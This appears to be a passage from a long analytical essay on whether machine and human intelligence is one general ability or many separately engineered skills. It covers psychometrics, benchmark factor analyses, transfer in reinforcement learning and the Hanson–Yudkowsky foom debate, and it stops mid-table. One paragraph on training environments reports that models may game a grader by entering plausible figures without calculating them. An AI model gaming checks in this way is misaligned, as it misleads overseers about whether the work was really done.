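In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that computers could play draughts as well as an adult but could not see or move about as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning for perhaps 100,000. We inherit a huge amount of machinery for seeing but not for algebra, so seeing feels effortless and algebra feels difficult. The observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, means that how hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to how hard it will be to program.

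Hanson made a related point about insects in a 2019 interview. He doubted that anyone could build a machine to solve all the problems an insect solves, even with as much hardware as an insect has, because an insect's intelligence consists largely of doing many little things reliably in complicated surroundings. If he is right, the oldest skills are also the most likely to need separate work. But deep networks learned to recognise objects without anyone first working out how evolution had solved the problem, so a fairly general method can learn at least one ancient skill. And if abstract reasoning is as recent as Moravec thought, there cannot be much special machinery behind it.

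Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves drew a more pessimistic lesson from biology in their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*. The article replied to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts a "singularity" by 2045, driven by machines more intelligent than people. Allen and Greaves argued that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they usually need to describe it, which they called the complexity brake. They claimed that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain "to do a particular thing" (quoted in Kling, *The Complexity Brake*), and that the closer we look at brains, the more variation between neurons we find (quoted in The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). So even if computers improve exponentially, understanding of the brain may advance more slowly as it gets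 deeper.

How much this matters for AGI depends on whether engineers need to understand the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three ways to get the necessary software in Allen's argument: understanding the brain scientifically in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. The brake applies mainly to the first. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues for the second, since a good enough scan could let people simulate a brain without understanding it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports Allen and Greaves's counterargument that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because you would also need to know how the parts work together.

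Their comparison works less well as an argument against building from scratch, because engineers built working aircraft long before anyone could simulate a bird. The researchers who trained today's neural networks did not first understand the brain either. They also don't fully understand what their networks have learned, so a version of the brake may return when a network lacks some ability and nobody can tell why. Allen and Greaves wrote a year before deep networks became the leading approach, and their argument now looks like a good reason to doubt forecasts based on neuroscience, but it applies much less to machines that learn.

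### The evidence for one general ability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and to be better at telling musical notes apart. Psychologists have since found that scores on almost any two tests of mental ability correlate positively, so a person's score on one helps predict their score on the other. Spearman proposed that the tests all measure, to different degrees, a single general factor, which he called *g*.

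The general factor is a weighted sum of test scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the difference between people as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies the same mathematics to language models, reports that the factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in human scores. General factors from independently assembled sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95. The factor also predicts school results, job performance and health. These results are strong by the standards of psychology, and a theory of completely separate abilities would have trouble explaining them.

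But 40 to 60% leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and that half has a pattern too. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised knowledge, such as vocabulary. Fluid reasoning usually begins to decline in early adulthood, while vocabulary keeps growing for decades. His student John Horn added further abilities, and in 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results and arranged the abilities he found in three layers. At the bottom are dozens of narrow abilities, such as speed at simple arithmetic or memory for lists of words. Above them are the broad abilities, including Cattell's two, and *g* is at the top.

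This is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, from which Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities in their definition of AGI. Although the model bears his name, Horn never accepted that the general factor at the top was real. As a description of test scores, the model allows that intelligence may be partly one ability and partly many.

Brain anatomy also provides evidence. The cerebral cortex, a folded sheet that makes up most of the human brain's weight, has the same basic six-layer arrangement of cells almost everywhere, whether a region deals with sight, touch or language. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every region performs the same basic operation and that regions differ mainly in what they are connected to. The arrangement does vary in places. The region that first receives signals from the eyes is much more densely packed with neurons than most others,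 and one of the layers is barely visible in the region that controls movement.

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested the idea in newborn ferrets, whose brains are still very immature. They removed some of the normal targets of the nerve fibres from the eyes and cut the path that carries sound towards the cortex, so that fibres from the eyes grew into the vacant relay for hearing. Cells in the cortex that would have processed sound came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, although their layout was less orderly. In an experiment from 2000, ferrets rewired on one side of the brain learned to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light shown only to the normal side. When the light was shown to the rewired side instead, the ferrets went to the spout for light. They seemed to see with a region that normally processes sound, though less sharply than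 normal.

These experiments show that much of what makes a region visual comes from its input. However, sight and hearing are both senses that involve finding patterns in a changing signal, and nobody has shown that the same piece of cortex could have learned to plan or understand speech. The surgery also left the rest of the animal's brain, including its inborn wiring, largely unchanged.

New skills may be the strongest evidence for a general ability. Modern chemistry is about 250 years old, or roughly ten generations, and for most of that time hardly anyone practised it, so evolution cannot have built a module for it. Nor can evolution have built one for reading, which is about 5,000 years old and which most people's ancestors could not do until quite recently. A defender of massive modularity can reply that a chemist uses older modules, such as those for handling objects, counting and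 learning from other people. That is plausible, but something must then choose the modules and combine them for a purpose that none of them evolved for. Whatever does this is close to what opponents of massive modularity mean by general intelligence.

### How many small parts can look like one ability

The positive correlations between tests do not prove that one mechanism produces them. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed this in 1916. He supposed that the mind contains many small independent elements and that each test draws on a sample of them. Tests would then correlate because their samples overlap.

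Suppose there are nine elements. People vary in how strong they are in each one, and strength in one is unrelated to strength in the others. A person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths in the six elements it uses.

| Test | Elements it uses |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Arithmetic | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Puzzles | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |

If each element has a variance of 1, each test score has a variance of 6, because the variances of independent elements add up. Any two tests share three elements, and only these contribute to their covariance, which is therefore 3. The correlation between two tests that use *a* and *b* elements and share *s* of them is

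*r* = *s* / √(*a* × *b*)

which gives 3/6, or 0.5, for every pair. A factor analysis of these three tests finds one dominant general factor that accounts for two thirds of the variation. Yet no element appears in all three tests. Since each element appears in exactly two of them, the general factor is proportional to the sum of a person's nine strengths. It is a true summary of how well someone does overall, but it isn't a part of the mind.

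Random overlaps also produce this result. If there are thousands of elements and each test uses a random half of them, any two tests will share about a quarter of all the elements, or half of those each test uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first factor accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%, of the variation, which is within the range Krakauer reports for people.

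Thomson's model also makes Hanson's joke about von Neumann less absurd than he intended. Suppose there are 100,000 elements and each person has a 50% chance of having each one. People then have 50,000 elements on average, with a standard deviation of about 158. Someone four standard deviations above average, roughly one person in 30,000, has only about 630 more elements than average. Such a person would do better than average at almost everything without any special ingredient.

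This does not prove Thomson right. A single mechanism, such as the speed or reliability of neurons, would also make all the correlations positive. So would a process in which abilities help one another to grow, as when good reading makes it easier to learn history. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, the well-established statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single cause behind it that remains a theoretical possibility. Training experiments have not settled the question. A 2016 review by Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found that people who practise working-memory tasks get better at similar tasks but show no convincing gain in general reasoning. That result fits the idea that each task uses its own sample of elements, but it also fits the idea of one general capacity that practice cannot change.

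*g* is also of limited use to an engineer because factor analysis measures what makes people differ and cannot detect anything that everyone has equally. If all healthy children were born with the same excellent mechanism for learning, it would contribute nothing to *g*, just as the number of legs explains none of the difference between fast and slow runners. Factor analysis would also miss a hundred separate modules if they were identical in everyone.

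### From the finished mind to its design

Even if an adult mind consists of many specialised parts, someone wouldn't necessarily have to design each one, because learning can produce them. In people who can read, a small region on the underside of the left side of the brain responds strongly to written words, in roughly the same place for readers of Chinese and of English. Damage to it can destroy the ability to read while leaving speech and even writing intact. The region is a module by most tests, but it cannot have evolved as a reading module. It became one through learning, and in people who never learned to read, the same region responds more to things such as faces and objects.

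*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that contrasts evolved modules with learned ones, treats the difference as a matter of how much information about particular skills comes from the genome and how much the brain acquires in a lifetime. A commenter in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, an online discussion of arguments against worrying about AI, uses the same idea against Hanson. The commenter accepts that adult brains contain many specialised modules but says that one very general learning system produces them. The commenter goes too far in saying that neuroscience directly contradicts evolved modules, since a ferret's cortex can take over sight without having learned everything from scratch. The commenter also concedes that progress in AI may still come from many mostly independent advances.

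The size of the genome gives some support to the view that human intelligence is one general learning ability. Kurzweil argued in his 2005 book that the genome contains too little information to specify the brain in detail, and in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) he complained that Allen and Greaves had not answered the book's arguments. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds about 775 million bytes for the whole body. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron takes about 36 bits, so listing where every connection leads would take about 450 trillion bytes, more than half a million times what the genome can hold. Evolution therefore cannot have shaped every circuit individually. The genome must contain rules for growing and adjusting circuits, with experience supplying much of the rest.

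However, 775 million bytes can still hold a great deal of inborn structure. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites a 2017 proposal by Brenden Lake and colleagues that any humanlike learner must start with some grasp of how objects behave, some grasp of other minds and a way of building complex ideas from simple ones. If they are right, people learn chemistry quickly partly because they start with these abilities. A general learner might then be a single design, but one that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, which would give little reason to expect engineers to find it this decade.

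In another post in *Our Future*, Hanson argues that human programmers can add new code whenever they like, while evolution had very little room for new circuits and had to keep reorganising old ones. Brains therefore ended up less modular than software but better integrated, which he thinks is why they handle broad tasks so well. This is slightly at odds with his view of the mind as a toolbox, but the two are compatible if the mind has many tools that each use parts of the others. In that case, engineers could not simply copy the tools one at a time. They would need a process that developed them all together. Training a large network is one such process, though it may not be the right one.

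The cost of separate skills also depends on how much of the work they share. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* gives an imaginary example in which general intelligence costs $999 billion to create and each task then costs $1 billion to add. The first task would cost $1,000 billion in all, but a thousand tasks would cost $1,999 billion, or about $2 billion each. Engineering the thousand tasks separately would be cheaper only if they cost less than that on average. An observer who counted automated tasks would see none until half of the $1,999 billion had been spent, and would then see them arrive very fast. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom Hanson quotes in *Our Future*, gives a reason to expect much of the work to be shared. He argues that if many AI services need similar faculties, it will probably be more efficient to combine them in one system.

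Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, argues the opposite. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that none reduces to any other. One is that a system's symbols must connect to things in the world, not just to other symbols. He concludes from this that no single advance in design, and no amount of scaling on its own, can produce AGI. He examines only six of the 23 in depth and calls the rest candidates that need fuller evidence.

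The conclusion doesn't follow even if all 23 requirements are real and independent. A bridge must be strong, light enough to stand up and resistant to rust. These are separate properties, but a single alloy may provide all of them. Whether one training method can likewise meet many requirements depends on the method. A longer list makes success less likely only if each item needs its own solution, which is what the two sides disagree about.

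### What would change Hanson's mind

Hanson told AI Impacts that evidence of an important difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates would shift his view, but he reads the research as showing none. In his reading, human and chimpanzee brains look much the same in fine detail, and a person who grew up without any culture would not be much cleverer than a chimpanzee. He thinks our ancestors became modestly better at watching others, copying them, controlling their hands and making distinct sounds, and that these improvements eventually crossed a threshold where useful discoveries began to accumulate from one generation to the next.

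He gave abstraction as an example of what a researcher might find. All brains seem to handle concrete details at the back and more abstract matters toward the front, but people can talk about abstractions in a way that other animals can't. If this ability depended on an extra piece of architecture, that would suggest a single innovation could make an enormous difference, and Hanson would have to give up part of his case for slow progress.

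He also explained why such a piece could be hard to find. In a typical program of 100,000 lines, a computer may spend 90% of its time on 100 of them. Brain tissue works in parallel, so the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90% of the brain, and a scientist who understood that part would still understand very little of the program. Hanson meant this as a warning to people who hope to copy the brain soon, but it also applies to anyone impressed by the uniform look of the cortex. It weakens his own evidence too, because a small and crucial difference between humans and chimpanzees would be just as easy to miss.

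A brain architecture shared with chimpanzees helps Hanson's argument less than he suggests. If people have the same kind of brain as chimpanzees, about three times as large and with a few improvements, then a modest change to an existing design was enough to take a species from cracking nuts to doing chemistry. That would be a very strong precedent for scaling. But the comparison doesn't show how many old, specialised tools the shared design already contained after hundreds of millions of years of evolution. And if most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from accumulated cultural discoveries, a machine that can learn them from books doesn't have to repeat the history that produced them.

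Hanson also proposed a more direct test that does not involve brains. Researchers could build AI systems with different architectures, vary the effort put into each, and measure how much of the difference in performance is due to the architecture. If a better architecture improves results by 10%, progress will depend mainly on many small additions, as he expects. If it improves them by a factor of 10 or 100, one discovery could put its owner far ahead of everyone else.

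## Do machines acquire skills together or one at a time?

To test whether a machine's skills share a cause, engineers can copy a network, give one copy extra training in algebra, and check whether it also becomes better at law than the other. If the skills share a cause, it should, and models that score well on one benchmark should score well on others. If the skills are separate, the extra training should improve little besides algebra, a model's score on one benchmark should be a poor guide to its score on the next, and each new skill should need its own data, reward and debugging.

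### A general factor in benchmark scores

Several researchers have applied factor analysis, which psychologists use on human test scores, to the test scores of language models. Ryan Burnell and colleagues did this in 2023 and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one dominant factor in a much larger sample. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found one, as did Krakauer.

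| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | One dominant factor, about 66% of the variation |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, 2026 | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | One factor, 90%, or 77% after allowing for release dates |

All the single-factor results exceed the 40 to 60% that psychologists usually find in people. Taken at face value, this means that abilities correlate more strongly across language models than across people. Burnell's result contradicts this less than it seems to, because 29 models is a small sample for 27 tasks, and some of the tasks tested plain text prediction rather than question answering.

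In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer calls the general factor G and gives each model a G score, its weighted total over five benchmarks. These scores kept rising. On a scale from 0 for the weakest model in the sample to 100 for the strongest, GPT-4 scores 58 and o1-preview, from September 2024, scores 100. The "fall" in the title refers to G's share of the differences between models of about the same age. G accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from the next six months.

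If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first factor's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

With five tests, a share of 92% corresponds to a correlation of 0.90, and a share of 77% to 0.71. A model's mathematics score still predicted its programming score well, though somewhat less accurately than before.

Krakauer thinks this happened because laboratories stopped using the same approach. In 2023 they all trained larger networks on more text, which improved everything at once, and in 2024 some began to specialise in code or reasoning. He may be right, but the average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks, the real differences between them shrink and chance errors account for more of the remaining variation, which would lower the correlations even if no laboratory specialised. Seven models per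 period are too few to tell these explanations apart. Krakauer also reports a share of 64% for the period after September 2024, but that figure comes from four models on a different set of four tests. His significance tests do not confirm a second factor in any period.

Krakauer also infers that models gain in one skill at the expense of another, because 7 of the 10 correlations that remain after subtracting G from the scores are negative. This claim deserves more suspicion, since the subtraction itself produces most of the negative correlation. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in G, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

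### Other explanations for the factor

A general factor in benchmark scores is compatible with the view that engineers must work on each skill separately, provided that the same laboratories do most of that work. Scores could correlate across skills simply because well-funded laboratories paid for more improvement in every skill. Similarly, rich countries tend to have both better hospitals and better railways than poor ones, although better hospitals do not improve railways.

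Size is another possible cause of the dominant factor. One language model may have a hundred times as many parameters as another, a far larger difference than exists between human brains. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that ordinary factor analysis ignores this, so the main factor it finds tends to be a proxy for parameter count. Kearns proposed a statistical model in which size affects several distinct capabilities, which then affect the scores. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, this fitted better than ordinary factor analysis after accounting for complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared.

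Kearns's finding matters more to a psychologist than to an engineer. If making a network larger improves law, poetry and programming together, nobody has to improve them separately, whether or not the network has anything worth calling general intelligence. Size would be an especially convenient shared cause, since a laboratory can buy it. Shared training data would also make it unnecessary to engineer each skill separately. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so their scores may rise together because the text covers every subject, and collecting such text is a single task.

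A more awkward problem is that the factor could be an artifact of the choice of tests. Most benchmarks ask questions in text and have answers that can be checked by a program or against a key. Thomson showed a century ago that tests correlate when they draw on overlapping elements, and these benchmarks overlap heavily. To get away from them, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. One shows a grid of patterns with the last one missing, another requires a search through boxes for hidden tokens, and the third requires the player to notice that the rule for sorting cards has changed.

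The average over these three tests still correlated at 0.86 with the average over standard benchmarks, which supports a general factor. But scores on the picture version of the grid puzzle barely correlated with the standard average (0.09). The study compared at most ten models on this, so the true correlation could be much higher. In the box search, people did nearly perfectly once they could see a record of their earlier moves, because their difficulty was remembering. Several models had the whole record and still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 went from 0.63 to 0.99 in one picture condition when the researchers added a description in words that contained no new information. It could already search, but it could not reliably apply that skill to what it saw.

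Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think the search for one underlying intelligence is a mistake. They point out that the models that do best on Chollet's puzzles are not always the ones users prefer, and that rankings also change between question answering, picking names out of text and programming. In their view, a system is general if it does well across many tasks, whether or not one hidden quality explains this. But the explanation matters for judging whether AGI is coming, because it affects how much work the next skill will take.

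### Does training in one skill improve others?

Unlike correlations, training experiments can show whether learning one skill improves others. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared similar models pre-trained with and without computer code in their text. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms, and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%. It improved programming about twelvefold, so the benefit to other skills was very small compared with the direct effect.

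*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Maggie Huan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training a model on mathematics improves its other skills. The team examined more than 20 existing open models trained to reason, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried the gains over to other fields. They then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, using different methods. Copies that imitated worked solutions often got worse at general tasks, while copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields.

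Other results from the same year are less encouraging. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), Chuxuan Hu and colleagues compared open models before and after reinforcement learning, and also trained their own models on one field at a time. In both cases, the models improved greatly on tasks like those in training, but gains elsewhere were inconsistent and could vanish in fields that required a different pattern of reasoning.

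A third experiment may explain the disagreement. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues collected 92,000 problems in six fields. Models improved in mathematics, programming and science even when the reinforcement learning used problems from other fields. In logic puzzles, step-by-step simulation and questions about tables, they improved much only when trained on problems from the same field. Pre-training text commonly covers the first three fields but rarely the other three, so training in other fields seems to help most when the model has already learned most of the skill in pre-training.

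There is more direct evidence that reinforcement learning often brings out skills the model already has. Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a small model on a single mathematics problem, and its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, a larger gain than one problem could teach. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model at random, and it still gained about 21 points on the same set, compared with about 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards worked on the Qwen family of models but mostly failed on two other families. Since many published transfer experiments use Qwen models, including those by Huan and by Cheng, some of the transfer they found may come from skills the models already had, not from new skills spreading to other tasks.

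In a larger example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built two models from the same pre-trained network, an ordinary chat model called V3 and a reasoning model called R1. According to the published scores, R1's extra training affected some skills more than others.

| Task | V3 | R1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | +40.6 |
| Competition programming | 36.2% | 65.9% | +29.7 |
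| Graduate-level science questions | 59.1% | 71.5% | +12.4 |
| Repairing faults in real software | 42.0% | 49.2% | +7.2 |
| Following exact instructions | 86.1% | 83.3% | −2.8 |

R1's training differed from V3's in other ways too, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. But DeepSeek attributed the modest gain in software repair to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because checking a repair takes a long time. R1 had become far better at contest problems, but this did little to improve the related skill of software repair.

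Reasoning habits sometimes hurt a model's performance. Haznitrama and colleagues gave four models grid puzzles in text, each with eight possible answers, and the models did better with reasoning switched off. The researchers suspect that long chains of thought gave the models more chances to be misled by the wrong answers. When the models had to write their own answer instead of choosing one, switching off reasoning made no consistent difference.

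Learning theory offers some reason to expect transfer. For a learner with *m* examples of one task, the gap between its error on those examples and its error on new ones is, with probability 1 − *δ*, at most of the order of

√((*C* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *m*)

where *C* measures how flexible the learner is. Dhar and colleagues extend this to a learner that trains on *n* related tasks, and find that the limit shrinks by a factor of about √*n*. A hundred related tasks would make it ten times tighter. The catch is in the word "related". The limit applies to the gap between old and new examples, and a learner forced to handle tasks with conflicting demands may do badly on both. Their own illustration is a robot that must play handball, badminton and polo. The theory supports learning skills together when the skills have something in common, which is the point in dispute.

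### Practice made to order

Laboratories buy a great deal of practice material for individual skills, which they would have little reason to do if transfer between skills were strong. The material comes as reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring. An environment for financial modelling might contain a working copy of a spreadsheet program, a folder of company accounts, an instruction to forecast next year's cash flow, and a grader that checks the finished sheet.

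Building one takes more than writing an exam. Someone who knows the trade has to invent realistic tasks, and an engineer has to turn "a good forecast" into something a program can check. The difficulty must also suit the model. In a common training method, the model tries each task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

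Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the model succeeds in two of eight attempts. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. An environment that is too hard now may be useful in a few months and too easy a few months after that, when the laboratory will need a new one.

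Graders also need debugging. If the forecasting grader checks only the final figure, a model may learn to enter a plausible number without calculating it. Engineers have to read the attempts, find such shortcuts and block them, often more than once. Forecasting therefore needs its own reward and its own debugging, as the one-at-a-time view predicts.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes laboratories as intensely focused on increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, although pre-training continues to improve. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Part of the cost is experts' time. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, attributes rising benchmark scores partly to "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs,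 MDs, and other experts" to write questions and example answers for the skills the benchmarks measure.

Engineering each skill separately could still be affordable, despite these sums. The US Department of Labor's occupational database describes roughly 19,000 work tasks. If each needed 1,000 practice problems at $1,000 apiece, the total cost would be $19 billion, a small part of what the largest technology firms spend on AI in a year. The prices are guesses and many of the tasks are physical, but the calculation suggests that the number of skills is not the main obstacle. Skills that nobody has listed, or that change every month, are a harder problem. They are the basis of the best-known argument that reliance on training environments will make AGI arrive more slowly.

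### Patel's argument and the reply

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2025) presents a dilemma. If models will soon learn on the job, as people do, there is no point in training them beforehand to use web browsers and spreadsheets. Otherwise, AGI is not close. People don't need to rehearse every program they might ever use before they start work, so a machine that needs to lacks something basic.

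He finds the clearest case in robotics. With very little practice, a person can do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is evidently good enough. A learner as capable as a person could take over the controls. Because nobody has such a learner, companies go into a thousand homes to record people picking up dishes and folding laundry.

Patel also describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a network for it. Patel thinks this misses what makes the biologist worth employing. A laboratory would have to collect data and train a network for its own way of preparing slides, then do so again for the next small task and whenever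 the method changed. The biologist learns all of these from a few remarks and some experience.

Patel addresses two replies from people who expect fast progress. The first is that training environments only have to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make machines learn properly. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that an automated researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, so laboratories that teach such skills must expect to need them. The second reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it again for every customer. He accepts this for browsers and other standard tools, but says that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge of a particular firm.

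The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory may buy skills that it expects to become obsolete. An environment that costs $1 million and brings in $5 million within a year is a good investment even if a general learner makes it worthless the year after. Revenue from PowerPoint skills may likewise fund the research that replaces them. Spending on environments is therefore good evidence that laboratories don't count on humanlike learning within the next year or so, but much weaker evidence about 2030. Patel himself expects AGI within a decade or two, which is still fairly soon, though later than the people he is arguing with expect.

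Dario Amodei gave a different reply when Patel put the argument to him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He thinks environments are a means to general skill, as varied text was in pre-training. Early language models learned from narrow collections of text and did not generalise well to other kinds. Models began to generalise when developers trained them on text from across the internet, as they did for GPT-2. Amodei sees reinforcement learning following the same path, from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks, and he expects it to generalise more as the range of tasks grows. He admits it is a puzzle that models need so much more text than people do, but he guesses that it won't matter.

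There is already some evidence for the mechanism Amodei's argument depends on. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, observed that models trained on mathematics and code puzzles spontaneously learned to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches (quoted in Willison, 2025), habits that would be useful in almost any subject. OpenAI's results in programming contests also support this. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, its engineers gave a specialised version of o1 a hand-designed strategy for choosing among its attempts, and under contest rules it finished around the middle of the field. The later o3, with no such strategy, scored above the threshold for a gold medal on the same problems.

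A laboratory could test Amodei's claim by excluding whole kinds of work from training. If he is right, performance on the excluded work should rise as the number of training environments grows, and each new skill should need fewer practice tasks than the last. The published experiments cover one to six fields, far fewer than he has in mind. Cheng's results suggest that Amodei is partly right, and that training would have to include the fields where transfer failed.

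### AlphaGo Zero as an early test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, and Robin Hanson argued about the same issue in 2008, long before language models could do much. They debated whether a single AI system might improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson thought this was unlikely because, in his view, ability consists of many separate pieces of knowledge and no one group could find them all. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could be worth more than all the pieces.

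In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of its Go program had learned from games by human experts, but AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of the game and random play. A single network took a position as input, suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search used those suggestions to look ahead and usually found better moves than the network had proposed. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search and predict the winner, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated this over millions of games.

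Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, cited AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side of a debate with Hanson. The program passed human level within three days on four of Google's specialised chips. DeepMind discarded all the opening sequences and tactics that people had developed over centuries and still produced a stronger player. Yudkowsky argued that, on Hanson's view, the need for such accumulated knowledge should have kept progress slow, and a firm should have needed parts from many other firms to master a new field. He granted that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI and that Go, as a closed system, allows a program to learn by playing itself.

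Hanson had already answered a similar claim about Go. In Overcoming Bias' *How Different AGI Software*, he accepted that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference, but wrote that this is rare and that most innovation comes from detailed practice. He later placed AlphaGo Zero among the simple general tools that computer science has always produced, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, which are each superhuman at what they do. Most software still consists of complicated combinations of such tools, and he saw no sign that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool anyone would need.

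The evidence available in 2017 favoured Hanson's view. AlphaGo Zero's method had mastered only Go, and when DeepMind applied the method to chess and shogi later that year, it trained a separate network for each game. Few jobs have exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner, as Go does. However, in the discussion of AlphaGo Zero, a reader suggested that systems becoming steadily more capable without becoming more complicated would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and Hanson called this a reasonable description of the most relevant evidence.

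Language models soon supplied evidence of that kind. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters, and it could do many things that GPT-2 could not. An engineer can write the core of such a network in a few hundred lines of code. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out more extreme than his own side's position in the debate, because such simple designs were enough to produce systems that generalise.

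Other evidence fits Hanson's view better. AlphaGo Zero discarded human knowledge, but language models are trained on as much of it as their developers can find, and no laboratory has produced a comparable general system from a network that started with none. Although the networks are simple, the data pipelines, environments and graders around them have become very complicated, so much of the detail Hanson expected is in the training instead of the program. No single discovery has put its owner far ahead, either. Patel observes that the three leading companies trade the lead every month or so and that rivals quickly copy each advance.

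### What each stage of training contributes

Pre-training gives models many skills jointly. A single network trained only to predict text learns grammar, facts, translation, elementary programming and how to follow an example in its instructions. These skills share a design, a training run and a budget. Engineers choose and filter the text, but they don't design separate components for translation or programming. The skills don't all develop equally, because how well each one develops depends on how much relevant text there is, as the twelvefold effect of adding code shows.

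Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers produces gains that are partly shared across skills. Habits such as checking a result or trying another approach carry over well from mathematics to programming and science, which pre-training has already covered well, but poorly to kinds of reasoning that are rare in text. Across the published experiments, gains outside the trained field range from substantial to none, and some skills get slightly worse.

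Models still seem to learn particular kinds of work largely one at a time. They have generally needed practice on similar tasks, with a grader or a set of demonstrations, to use a spreadsheet over many steps, repair a large program or fold laundry reliably. They do learn more at once than earlier systems did, since one training environment now teaches a whole family of tasks, whereas an expert system needed a rule for each case. But models don't learn knowledge specific to a single workplace, such as how one laboratory prepares its slides, at any of these stages unless somebody writes it down or trains them on it.

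## What can today's systems not do, and how long do such gaps last?

Sceptics usually name five things that people do well and current systems do badly: learning on the job, learning from little experience, staying reliable through a long task, learning from video, and physical work. Some of these gaps have shrunk so fast that last year's measurements are out of date, while others have hardly changed since 2023.

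### An uneven profile

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models on the ten abilities in their definition of AGI, with ten points for each.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
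| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
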